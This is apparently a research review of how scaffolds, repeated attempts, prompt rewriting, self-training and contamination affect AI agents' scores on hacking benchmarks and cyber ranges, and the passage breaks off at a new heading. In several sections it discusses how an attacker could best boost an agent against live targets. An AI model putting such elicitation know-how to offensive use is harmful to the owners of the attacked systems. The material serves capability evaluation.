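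Turtayev and colleagues developed the agent on the same 85 tasks they used to score it. Wei and colleagues cite this work as an example of refining prompts by hand after inspecting failures. Turtayev and colleagues installed tools because the model had tried to use them on these tasks, tested several designs, and reported the best design's score as their headline result. The 95% score therefore probably overstates how well the agent would do on new challenges from the same competition.

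Some evidence suggests that tuning was not the main source of the gain. The choice of packages was among the changes most specific to these tasks, and removing the additional packages reduced the number of tasks solved by only three. ReAct is a general method that other researchers had already published, and the team's first version of it solved 83% of the tasks.

A held-out test set would better show whether gains carry over to unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues excluded ten InterCode-CTF tasks as unsolvable and split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They had a model repeatedly rewrite its own agent's workflow, guided only by scores on the development tasks, then evaluated the resulting workflows on both sets. This produced better workflows than the original, although performance varied a lot from one version to the next. Turtayev and colleagues had no comparable test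 set, so nobody knows how much of their 45-task gain would have carried over to unseen tasks.

Ji and colleagues entered CTFAgent in picoCTF 2024, a later edition of the competition from which InterCode-CTF's tasks come. CTFAgent solved 19 of 45 challenges and the agent framework from NYU CTF Bench solved 12, so the better agent kept its lead on new challenges. But its solve rate was only 42%, compared with 73% on InterCode-CTF.

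The mix of categories explains part of that drop, because InterCode-CTF has many general-skills tasks, which are easy for agents. If CTFAgent had solved each category at the rate it did on the 2024 challenges, it would have scored about 52% on InterCode-CTF's mix, which still leaves a gap of about 21 points. The 2024 challenges may have been harder, since Yang and colleagues included only puzzles they could solve themselves in InterCode-CTF. Tuning and contamination could also have raised the InterCode-CTF score.

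A solve in a tuned agent still shows that GPT-4o had the ability, as long as the adjustments didn't give away the answer, and general repairs such as a longer history don't. Tuning is therefore a weaker objection to claims about elicitation than to using the 95% as an estimate of performance on other high-school challenges.

The headline comparison is also uneven, because the 95% was reached with five attempts and Yang and colleagues' 40% with one. This explains only about six points of the gap, since the agent that scored 95% solved 89% in a single attempt.

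Some category scores are also based on very few tasks. Palisade Research advertises 100% in binary exploitation, which has only one task in the 85-task set, and in web exploitation, which has two.

### Signs of contamination

Turtayev and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the benchmark in training. An earlier agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes made up flags for unrelated tasks when it got stuck. In another run, an agent working on task 16 visited a web address from task 54 and returned that task's flag, so the model had probably seen task 54 before.

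To test this, the team told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns per task. It submitted the correct flag for nine tasks, or eight different puzzles, since two of the tasks are identical. Seven of the nine took only one or two turns, which the team interprets as a sign that those tasks were easy.

Task 35, one of the slower two, is hard to dismiss as easy. It is among the seven extra tasks that DeepMind excluded, and the British documentation lists it as needing internet access.

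Turtayev and colleagues conclude that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this may explain why GPT models had a higher baseline than Gemini. They still believe the gains from better agents are real.

The nine tasks alone make little difference to the result. Even if the best agent solved all nine, removing them from the benchmark leaves its score at 72 of 76, which is still 95%. Counting them as failures instead lowers it to 72 of 85, or 85%.

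However, the test detects only flags that the model can recite or guess. Many flags are hard to guess, like the one in the disk-image challenge, which ends in eight random-looking characters. A model might be unable to reproduce those characters but still have learned from a published solution which commands to run. The test would miss this contamination, and the model could solve the task partly from memory.

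Contamination is less of a concern when comparing scaffolds, because GPT-4o had the same training data in both. With the original loop it solved only 26 tasks, so whatever it remembered was not enough to solve most of the benchmark in that setup. Memory could still have contributed to the gain in ways the contamination test doesn't measure, because writing a thought before each action might help a model recall a solution, and more attempts allow more guesses.

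Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reveree* that newer models use both memory and real analysis. They tested the models on the 27 reverse-engineering tasks in InterCode-CTF, where the solver has to work out what a compiled program does, and on 61 harder ones from NYU's competition. The models could reproduce some picoCTF flags from the task descriptions alone, but when the researchers renamed or paraphrased the challenges, the models still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

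### How far the result reaches

GPT-4o already existed when Turtayev and colleagues tested it, but the 40% result from 2023 came from a different model. They never ran the original GPT-4 with ReAct. Structured output, which accounted for eight solved tasks in the ablation, was a GPT-4o feature, so part of the scaffold's improvement depended on a newer model. The best direct evidence for the original GPT-4 is that it solved 53 of 85 tasks with ten attempts in the old scaffold.

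Ji and colleagues solved 73 of 100 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, which narrows the gap in the evidence. Their score corresponds to between 59 and 71 of the 85 tasks, or 69% to 84%. A model from about the time of Yang and colleagues' test could therefore solve far more than 40% of the benchmark, at least with hints from a database.

GPT-4's difficulty changing its approach when the first one failed came at least partly from the setup. Yang and colleagues had inferred this weakness because GPT-4 never solved a task after its fourth turn and tended to repeat commands with small changes. With a closely related model, CTFAgent solved some tasks after more than 20 turns.

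Turtayev and colleagues write that little engineering may be enough to unlock these abilities, while Palisade Research's summary acknowledges that it took significant effort. ReAct was already available in 2023, but *InterCode* had tested it that year on other tasks with mixed results, so the early testers had little reason to expect it to help so much on CTF tasks.

By 2026, the choice of prompt hardly mattered on the easier tasks. Benkraouda and colleagues tested four models with several prompting strategies. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 25 of the 27 InterCode-CTF reverse-engineering tasks with each of four strategies, including ReAct and a plain prompt, and GPT-5 solved 24 with the plain prompt. GPT-4 had solved seven in 2023. But the plain prompt still ran inside a modern scaffold with a planner and specialized tools, so these results don't show how the new models would do in the original loop.

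Newer models also have little room left to improve on the benchmark as a whole. In February 2026, the maintainers of the British version ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 once each on 78 tasks, using a simple agent that allowed three wrong guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 89.7%. More than a year earlier, Turtayev and colleagues' agent had scored 89% in a single attempt on a slightly different set of tasks. The standard errors are about three points, so these results are too close to rank.

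GPT-4o's low score was mostly due to its scaffold. The maintainers couldn't repeat DeepMind's original test because Google had retired the Gemini 1.0 models, so Gemini's score of 24 out of 81 will probably remain unexplained.

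## Finding which agent changes produce the gain

A new agent usually differs from the old one in several ways, so a higher score for the same model doesn't show which change helped. Testers find out by adding or removing one change at a time while keeping the model, tasks and number of attempts the same. Published headline figures often come from comparisons that don't meet all of these conditions.

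### Project Naptime's tools and attempts

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built an agent called Naptime and ran it on two parts of CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of small, buggy test programs. They reported that scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows and from 24% to 76% on "advanced memory corruption".

In a buffer-overflow task, the program copies its input into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites a number stored nearby. The model gets half marks for an input that changes the number and full marks for one that changes it to a required value. In Meta's test, the model received the source code and had to give the input immediately, without writing out its reasoning or running the program.

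Naptime lets the model reason and gives it up to 16 steps per attempt. Its tools are a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a reporter that triggers an automatic check for success. The model can calculate the exact bytes it needs, run the program on them and adjust them if they narrowly fail.

Both buffer-overflow tests used GPT-4 Turbo, but the model had one attempt in Meta's test and at least ten when Naptime scored 100%. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's prompt repeatedly without the agent, so we can separate the effect of the agent from that of the extra attempts.

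| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Prompt only, 1 attempt | Prompt only, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory corruption, with better crash detection | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with a shortcut removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, the agent raised the score by 69 points with a single attempt. Twenty attempts without the agent reached only 20%, and each success received half credit. Most of the gain therefore came from the agent, but Glazunov and Brand didn't test written reasoning without the tools, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

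The memory-corruption headline is weaker. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, not the 24% the headline starts from, so the comparison probably changes the model too. The goal in these tasks is to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, which stops a program at memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. This change to the test doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 32% without an agent. Naptime with one attempt added only four points.

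Many of the programs also contained an unintended shortcut, a function that crashed on any unexpected character. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the final score fell from 76% to 55%.

On these tasks, the agent and the extra attempts together added more than the sum of their separate gains. With the shortcut removed, Naptime alone added 6 points, 20 attempts alone added 6, and the two together added 29. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would explore several ideas within one run, but found this very inefficient, so they designed Naptime around separate runs. In Turtayev and colleagues' tests on InterCode-CTF, by contrast, extra attempts added less with the better agent.

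A single sentence in the prompt could also matter a lot. Meta's buffer-overflow prompt doesn't mention that the solver has to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the score of the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to as much as 72% in Naptime with 20 attempts.

### Interactive tools in EnIGMA and CTFAgent

An ordinary scaffold runs a command and returns the output when the command finishes. This doesn't work for a debugger or a connection to a remote server, which stays open and waits for more input. EnIGMA's interactive tools keep such programs running between turns, so the model can pause a program and inspect its memory, or send a server one line and read the reply before choosing the next.

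In EnIGMA's ablation, the worked demonstrations in the prompt contributed more than the interactive tools featured in the paper's title. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2% from the demonstrations and 2.1% from the tools. The full agent solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench. One likely reason the demonstrations contributed more is that they can affect every run, while a debugger helps only on challenges that call for one.

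CTFAgent fell from 73 solved tasks to 61 on InterCode-CTF when Ji and colleagues removed its interactive environment. That module has three parts:

- It keeps connections to servers open, as EnIGMA does.
- It replaces the free decompiler Ghidra with a commercial one that produces clearer results.
- It adds hand-written hints when the model uses certain tools. For example, a model that asks for raw machine instructions gets a reminder to look at the decompiled code.

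The ablation removes all three together, so it can't show which one accounts for the 12 lost tasks. The losses were spread over reverse engineering, forensics, general skills, binary exploitation and cryptography, which suggests that server connections don't explain all of them.

Ji and colleagues also judged by hand whether the agent had found a valid approach, even when it didn't get the flag. The full agent found one on 82 tasks and solved 89% of those. Without the interactive environment, it found a valid approach on 69 tasks and solved 88% of them. Without the hints from the knowledge database, it found one on 76 tasks but solved only 78% of them. Based on these counts, the environment's tools seem to have helped the model mostly to see what was wrong with a program, and the database to exploit it. This differs from the paper's conclusion that the environment helps mainly with carrying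 out an attack.

The relative importance of the two modules also depended on the tasks. On InterCode-CTF, they mattered about equally. On the harder NYU CTF Bench, the full agent solved 18 of 200 challenges. It solved 13 without the database and 8 without the interactive environment, no better than the benchmark's original agent. Ji and colleagues ran each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

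### Five modifications within one budget

Wei and colleagues compared a wider range of changes. They imagined an attacker with an openly available model, no outside knowledge, no stronger model to learn from, and 8 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct and the NYU CTF Bench scaffold, without the tool that lets the agent give up. With 20 turns, this agent solved 58% of the 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in a single attempt.

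| Modification | How it works | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts each task afresh until it succeeds | 33 attempts of 20 turns, or 5 of 50 |
| More turns | The agent can go on for longer in one attempt | Gains stop at 40 turns, after about 2.5 hours |
| Prompt rewriting | After a failure, the model adds advice to the task prompt for the next attempt | 15 attempts |
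| Self-training | The model is fine-tuned on its own successful runs | One cycle, which takes 7.1 hours |
| Workflow rewriting | The model rewrites the code that controls each turn | About three rewrites |

The best result within the budget was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, a rise from 58% to at least 81%. However, the best result measures success over many attempts, while the baseline measures success in one.

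The average number of failed tasks shows how much the attempts mattered:

| Agent | Attempts | Tasks still failing, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent, 10 turns | 1 | 18.7 |
| Base agent, 20 turns | 1 | 16.2 |
| Base agent, 30 turns | 1 | 15.1 |
| Self-trained for five passes | 1 | 16.8 |
| Workflow rewritten twice | 1 | 13.2 |
| Base agent, 20 turns | 10 | 7.0 |
| Prompt rewritten after each failure | 10 | 6.7 |

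Given ten attempts, the unchanged agent solves all but about 7 tasks. Its success rate of 81% is already 39% above the baseline, so rerunning it could have produced nearly all of the headline gain.

Comparisons between scaffolds have a similar problem, because each added scaffold also gives the model another attempt. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), from a security vendor, ran one model in four scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The best scaffold solved 15, and the four together solved 17. The paper presents this as evidence that scaffolds complement each other, but the 17 should be compared with the number solved across four runs of the best scaffold.

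Extra turns helped much less on hard tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, going from 10 turns to 30 raised the average number of solves from about 5 to 7 out of 200. Over the same range, failures caused by badly formatted output rose from 14 to 61. Wei and colleagues suggest that long histories make the model more likely to drift from the required format. In one run with a limit of 60 turns, the agent gave the same response from the fifth turn to the last.

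### Why advice from a failed attempt can help

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, plain resampling gives it a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But each new attempt discards everything the agent learned in the failed ones, so the model may keep starting down the same wrong path.

Prompt rewriting is meant to raise the chance of success on later attempts. After a failed run, the model reads the transcript and the reason the run ended, then writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the prompt for a fresh attempt. If the advice raised the chance of success from 5% on the first attempt to 15% on each later one, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Bad advice could instead lower the chance of success on later attempts.

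Wei and colleagues found that rewriting beat resampling for the same number of attempts, and they call rewriting the modification with the highest potential for risk. But after ten attempts, 6.7 tasks still failed with rewriting and 7.0 with resampling, a difference of only 0.3. On the first attempt, before any rewriting, the same base agent averaged 16.2 failures in one count and 15.1 in the other. That difference of 1.1 is due to chance, and it is larger than the difference between the methods after ten attempts.

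The estimate for resampling may also be too low. Wei and colleagues appear to have drawn runs at random with replacement from a set of 12, so a sample of ten attempts would contain only about seven different runs.

They credit rewriting with reducing formatting failures from 2.9 tasks to 0.2, but resampling alone reduced such failures from 2.4 to 0.1. Most formatting errors were evidently accidents that a second attempt avoided without any advice.

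Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that independent attempts solved more competitive programming problems than agents that refined their work, when both had the same amount of money or the same number of model calls. The agents' failed runs had several recurring weaknesses, including cycling through similar wrong strategies.

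### Targets that cannot be reset

Repeated attempts and prompt rewriting require a target that the attacker can reset, such as a copied program file. A live website may block the attacker's address after the first suspicious query, so Wei and colleagues use pass@1 for such targets.

Most of the 40% gain disappears under this rule. In the failure counts, the best single-attempt agent has a rewritten workflow and failed about three fewer tasks than the base agent, a gain of 8 percentage points. More turns can help too, but the agent can't undo a harmful action it took early in the attempt.

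An attacker facing a live target would therefore do better to prepare in advance, for example by gathering information about the target, building a copy and using it to improve the agent. Wei and colleagues treat workflow rewriting and self-training as this kind of preparation. This preparation takes more computing power because each new version needs a full round of testing on the practice tasks.

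Resampling also depends on knowing when to stop. CTF benchmarks show the agent whether a flag is correct, and a real attacker can usually tell whether they have gained access or decrypted a file.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

Self-training is the hardest modification to classify, because it changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues ran the base agent once on the 54 development tasks and kept the 33 successful runs. They split these into 181 prompt-response pairs and fine-tuned the model on them for five or ten passes.

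The paper reports that the five-pass version did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts tried. But its failure counts rose from 16.2 tasks before the training to 16.8 after. These results conflict, so any gain was probably small. On the development tasks, the ten-pass version did better than the five-pass one in a single attempt but worse over many, because its attempts had become more alike. The number of tasks it failed by repeating the same command rose from 0.9 to 1.8.

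This can reasonably be called elicitation, because every example was the model's own work and no new knowledge about hacking entered the model. The only outside information was which runs had produced the flag. Such training should mostly make the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists fine-tuning among its methods for finding a model's full capabilities.

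The counterargument is that the tuned model is a different model. A trend line that counts its score as the old model's mixes the effects of training and scaffolding.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of new training. The researchers collected 6,188 solutions that people had written up after CTF competitions. Two copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, then simulated solving the challenges, one as the player and the other as the computer terminal. The copy playing the terminal could see the human solution and give hints. The researchers fine-tuned other models on 9,464 of the resulting transcripts and tested them before and after fine-tuning in the same scaffold, an improved version of EnIGMA.

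Qwen3-32B rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on InterCode-CTF and from 4.7% to 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench after training added knowledge from human experts and another model to its weights. Because the weights changed, the gain counts as model improvement, even though the scaffold and the original model stayed the same.

Yet even here some of the gain may be elicitation. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained for software work went from 0% to 46.2% on InterCode-CTF after the extra training. A general model of the same size scored 34.1% without it, so the first model's 0% probably reflects trouble with the scaffold's format more than a complete lack of ability.

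Giving the untuned model many attempts can help show whether training improved reliability or added a new ability. If the untuned model sometimes solves tasks that the tuned model solves on the first try, the training mostly improved reliability. If it never solves them in hundreds of attempts, the tuned model has probably gained a new ability. Testers should also read the runs they train on. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* distinguishes real exploits from shortcuts that yield the same flag, and training on every successful run would reinforce both.

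Whether to count self-training as elicitation depends on the purpose of the analysis. A risk assessor should count it if attackers can download the weights or pay for fine-tuning, because they could then do the same training. For a trend in model ability, it is cleaner to plot the tuned version as a separate model and say how it was made.

### What the held-out tasks protect against

Wei and colleagues split their tasks into development and test sets with a similar mix of difficulty, measured by how often the base agent solved each task in ten runs. The split matters most for self-training and workflow rewriting. A tuned model might have memorized the development flags, and a rewritten workflow might contain a trick that works only on the development tasks, but neither would help on the test set.

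Automatic workflow search carries this risk. Wei and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier system, ADAS. *Strategist* (2026) compared its own method with ADAS and four other systems on ten benchmarks. Many of the strategies those five systems produced fit the few development questions but failed on the test set. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the workflow failed 13.2 test tasks after two rewrites and 13.4 after nine, so the additional search brought no benefit.

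The division does not address repeated attempts or prompt rewriting, because both work directly on the test tasks and use the flag checker's response. Using this response is legitimate when the attacker would get the same response from the real target.

The split also can't rule out contamination. Both sets come from picoCTF, whose challenges and solutions have been public for years, so the model may have seen either set in training. A gain on the picoCTF test tasks also may not carry over to other competitions. With 36 test tasks, each one is worth 2.8 percentage points.

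### Why the sizes may differ for 2026 models

Glazunov and Brand, Ji and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all tested models from 2023 and 2024, which could fail at basics such as following a format. A scaffold that repairs such failures helps less when the model seldom makes them. For example, the rewritten workflows in Wei and colleagues' experiment cut formatting failures from 2.9 tasks to zero. That part of the gain would not exist for a model that already formats its output correctly.

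Some direct comparisons support the view that scaffolds help weaker models more. *RubricRefine* (2026) removed parts of a scaffold that checks a model's tool use before it runs. This lowered scores by up to 15.8 points for the weaker GPT-4.1-mini and up to 5.8 for GPT-4o. In security work, *Cochise* (2026) notes reports that minimal scaffolds are competitive when the model is strong, while added structure still helps small models. Naptime is a counterexample, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from it on buffer overflows. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability to use complex tools. Scaffolds may therefore help models of middling ability most, because these models can use the tools but still need them.

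Newer models can still benefit greatly from added tools and instructions. *CTIFoundry* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on analyzing cyber threat reports, a different task from CTFs. Specialized search tools alone raised its score by 6.2 points, written instructions for each task alone raised it by 13.6, and both together raised it by 21.9. Advice after failed runs also still helps, but how much depends on the model. *DENSE* (2026) compared a structured method of learning from failures with simple self-reflection on hard command-line tasks. After three rounds, the structured method scored 10.3 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.3 points higher with GPT-5.5.

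Many current agents also include changes that researchers once had to add. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that six of nine coding agents it classified refine a failed solution with feedback by default. Adding a separate refinement step would probably help less than it did with older agents. Token budgets also differ, since few early tests allowed very large ones.

Tracing a gain has also become harder where developers train a model to use their own scaffold. *AutoformBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 341 mathematical tasks in both a common scaffold and Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, with the same budget of $200 per task. Claude Code solved 20 tasks that the common scaffold did not. In 18 of them, the agent took the same mathematical approach in both scaffolds but stopped before finishing in the common one. The cause might be Claude Code's prompt, the way it shortens long histories,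 or the model's training with its tools, and outside testers can't switch off any of these separately.

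## Keeping the agent fixed and changing the model

To isolate the model effect, testers keep the scaffold, budget and tasks the same and change only the model. The budget is hard to keep equal because newer models often cost more per token, so a fixed dollar budget buys fewer tokens. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, came fairly close to this kind of controlled comparison on the 104 XBOW web-security challenges. They used ordinary coding agents with no special security features and tried to change one part at a time.

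### Three coding agents with one model

Before changing the model, the researchers had to choose a scaffold. They compared three command-line programs that let a model write and run code (OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Pi), using GPT-5 in each. A coding agent can attack a website by writing a script that sends requests, reading the responses and revising the script, so it makes a good baseline for systems built specially for hacking.

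For each challenge, a control program starts the vulnerable site and plants a new random flag, so a flag memorized in training is useless. The program then starts the agent in an isolated environment, gives it the site's address, and stops the agent when it has spent $0.75. The attempt counts as a solve if the new flag appears anywhere in the transcript. Dhakal and colleagues ran each setup through all 104 challenges twice. The table includes their later runs with other prompts and models.

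| Model and scaffold | Cap per challenge | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Codex | $0.75 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| GPT-5, OpenCode | $0.75 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| GPT-5, Pi | $0.75 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5, Codex, security task prompt | $0.75 | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | $32.81 |
| GPT-5, Codex, security system prompt | $0.75 | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | $32.28 |
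| GPT-5.2, Codex | $1.50 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | $5.00 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 | $69.53 |

In the first pass, Codex solved 13 more challenges than OpenCode and 12 more than Pi. To check whether luck could explain these gaps, Dhakal and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for two agents that attempt the same tasks. The test ignores every challenge that both agents solved or both failed, since those give no information about which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each remaining challenge would be like a coin toss. With n such challenges, of which the weaker agent won c, the exact two-sided p-value is

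p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

The paper gives a p-value of 0.015 for Codex against OpenCode but doesn't report how many challenges each agent solved that the other didn't. A split of 19 to 6 would produce that value. For Codex against Pi, a split of 18 to 6 would produce the reported 0.023. If the test for Codex against OpenCode instead compared 70 of 104 with 57 of 104, as if the two agents had faced different challenges, the p-value would be about 0.06. Pairing the results by challenge makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation in challenge difficulty.

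Although all three agents had the same cap, Codex cost more than twice as much per pass as the other two, which stopped exploring sooner on many challenges. Two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 in total, less than one pass of Codex, and solved 67 challenges between them to Codex's 70. The two scaffolds were about equally good value for an attacker who can retry freely.

Dhakal and colleagues also tried two security-specific prompts in Codex, one with detailed instructions in the task prompt and the other with them in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task). Codex solved fewer challenges on average with these prompts (61 and 64) than with the default (70), and both cost more to run.

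The flips between passes show how much of this could be luck. Codex solved 70 challenges both times, but 22 challenges changed between solved and unsolved. If an agent has probability p of solving a challenge, two passes disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of its result in a single pass. The 22 flips therefore imply a standard deviation of √11, or about 3.3 challenges, for one pass. On this estimate, the task prompt's shortfall is about three times the error expected from luck, so the prompt probably did some harm. The system prompt's shortfall is less than twice the expected error, which is weak evidence of harm.

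### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same agent

Dhakal and colleagues chose Codex with its default prompt, then changed the model. GPT-5 had solved an average of 67.3% of the challenges over its two passes, compared with averages of 79.8% for GPT-5.2 and 92.3% for GPT-5.5. Each new model solved 13 more challenges per pass than the last, a gain at least four times the error expected from chance. Unsolved challenges fell from 34 to 21 and then to 8, so the change to GPT-5.5 removed a larger share of the remaining failures.

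The spending cap rose with the model, from $0.75 to $1.50 and then $5.00, so the swap did not fully isolate the model's effect. To check for this, Dhakal and colleagues counted the challenges that GPT-5.5 solved within the two lower caps, and found 89 for $0.75 or less and 93 for $1.50 or less. The paper does not specify whether the 89 comes from one pass or from both together. The matching figure for GPT-5 is 70 for one pass and 81 for both, so the gain at the original cap is either 19 challenges or 8. Dhakal and colleagues caution that such a count can't fully reproduce what would have happened under a lower cap.

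Token counts strengthen the case for a real model effect. GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5 while processing far fewer tokens, with 102.9 million over its two passes compared with 183.7 million for GPT-5. GPT-5.5's failed attempts cost an average of $3.47 each, while its successful ones cost $0.44.

GPT-5.5 also did better than GPT-5 in all twelve vulnerability categories that the paper lists. On template injection, where a site runs part of an attacker's input as code, the solve rate rose from 50% to 92%. Several categories have only six or seven challenges, and in two of them GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

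Contamination is a bigger problem here than in tests that change only the scaffold, because a newer model may have been trained on more published solutions to XBOW's challenges, which have been public since 2024. The random flags prevent a model from submitting a memorized answer, but it could still have memorized where the weakness is. Dhakal and colleagues suggest testing on unpublished targets, or on altered versions of the challenges that work the same way.

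### Why two passes should not be compared with one

The same paper compares Codex with two systems built for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). MAPTA divides the work among three roles, one of which must confirm that an exploit works. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, estimates how hard a line of attack will be, and searches a tree of possible attacks. Dhakal and colleagues compared Codex's average single-pass score on the nearest matching model with the published scores for both systems, which they did not rerun.

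MAPTA's published score with GPT-5 is 76.9%, 9.6 points above Codex. PentestGPT V2's published score with GPT-5.2 is 85.0%, 5.2 points above Codex. If the specialised systems vary from run to run about as much as Codex does, MAPTA's lead is probably real, but PentestGPT V2's could easily be due to chance.

Across two passes, however, Codex solved 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly more than each rival's published score. Dhakal and colleagues point out that repeated runs of a plain agent can match or exceed a specialised system. They acknowledge that two passes aren't the same as one published run, and they don't use the two-pass figures to calculate the gaps.

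Codex's own results show how misleading such a comparison can be. Its first pass solved 70 challenges, and its two passes together solved 81. All 11 differences favor the combined result, because a second pass can only add solves. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.001, a statistically significant difference even though both results come from Codex.

A fair comparison would give MAPTA a second pass too, or match the total cost. One pass of MAPTA cost $21.38 and two passes of Codex cost $55.42, so Codex, the plain agent, cost about 2.6 times as much and solved one more challenge. The cost comparison with PentestGPT V2 is less clear because its published $0.18 per challenge is a median, which a few very expensive failures barely affect, while Codex's $0.49 is an average.

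The choice of baseline matters at least as much. MAPTA's lead would be 23.5 points against OpenCode and 26.9 against Pi. Dhakal and colleagues used the strongest of their three plain agents, a stricter test of whether MAPTA's special design adds anything. They also had to repair about 40 of the benchmark's targets, so their agents and the published systems did not attempt exactly the same targets.

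Comparing scaffolds without accounting for the model would be even worse. GPT-5.5 in plain Codex scored higher than the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reached with Claude Opus 4.5, but the models differ, so this doesn't show that Codex is the better scaffold.

### One model in several scaffolds on Cybench

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* covers the reverse case, keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. The researchers chose alias2-mini, a model of middling ability, because a stronger one would have solved most of the easier tasks in any scaffold and hidden the differences. On 33 Cybench tasks, the model solved 15 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 15 in Codex, 10 in a small scaffold called GCAI, and 7 in CAI, an older security framework. In a separate run, it solved 10 in a fifth scaffold, from Mistral.

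The scaffold therefore made a large difference for this model, but part of that difference came from unequal budgets. All the scaffolds had the same time limit per task, but CAI was also capped at $10 and 100 turns. It ran 386 commands across the 33 tasks, while Claude Code ran 8,370. GCAI had a separate advantage because its developers had a model rewrite it repeatedly and kept only the versions that scored better on Cybench tasks.

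The researchers then ran the four main scaffolds at the same time and had them post their findings to a shared folder. This combined system solved 19 tasks, while the four separate runs had solved 17 between them. Running the four side by side without the folder also solved 17, so sharing may have added two solves. However, each system was run only once, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

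All but one of the paper's authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the model and has a commercial interest in systems of this kind. The study also had no repeated runs of the best scaffold to compare with the combination. The combined system cost $5,480, while one run in Codex cost $1,713, so three Codex runs would have cost slightly less. On the XBOW challenges, a second pass of Codex with GPT-5 raised the total by 16%. A similar gain here would raise 15 solves to about 17, as many as the four scaffolds reached together.

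### Three OpenAI models on a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the largest recent difference between models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

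Zero Energy is a cyber range, a single network with no planted route where the agent has to find and carry out a whole attack. A CTF benchmark instead has many separate puzzles, each with a deliberately planted weakness. Twelve successes on Zero Energy show that a model is reliable on that network but give little information about other networks. The range had no security staff to notice an attack and respond, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

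Isolating the model's effect would require giving all three models the same scaffold and limits. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the models and the range but not the scaffold or limits. AISI also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompts, as Thesis9 notes. This is a serious possibility because AISI's studies of token budgets on other ranges found that longer runs got further. The result is strong evidence that the Astra models can break into such a network, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can't.

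A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. If all three models had the same access, the error made the range easier without favoring any of them.

Even when test conditions match, a jump from 0% to 100% on a range can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 4% of runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would complete it in about 74%. This is only a rough picture because real agents can recover from mistakes, but a modest gain at each step can still greatly increase how often a model completes the attack.

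Tests on separate challenges found smaller gaps between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports average success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra on simulated network attacks. The rates were 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 51% and 52% on evading detection. Several of these scores are close to the maximum, so the real difference may be larger, and a harder test such as Zero Energy could show it.

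Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs were faster and cheaper. The median one took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### When the scaffold suits one model better

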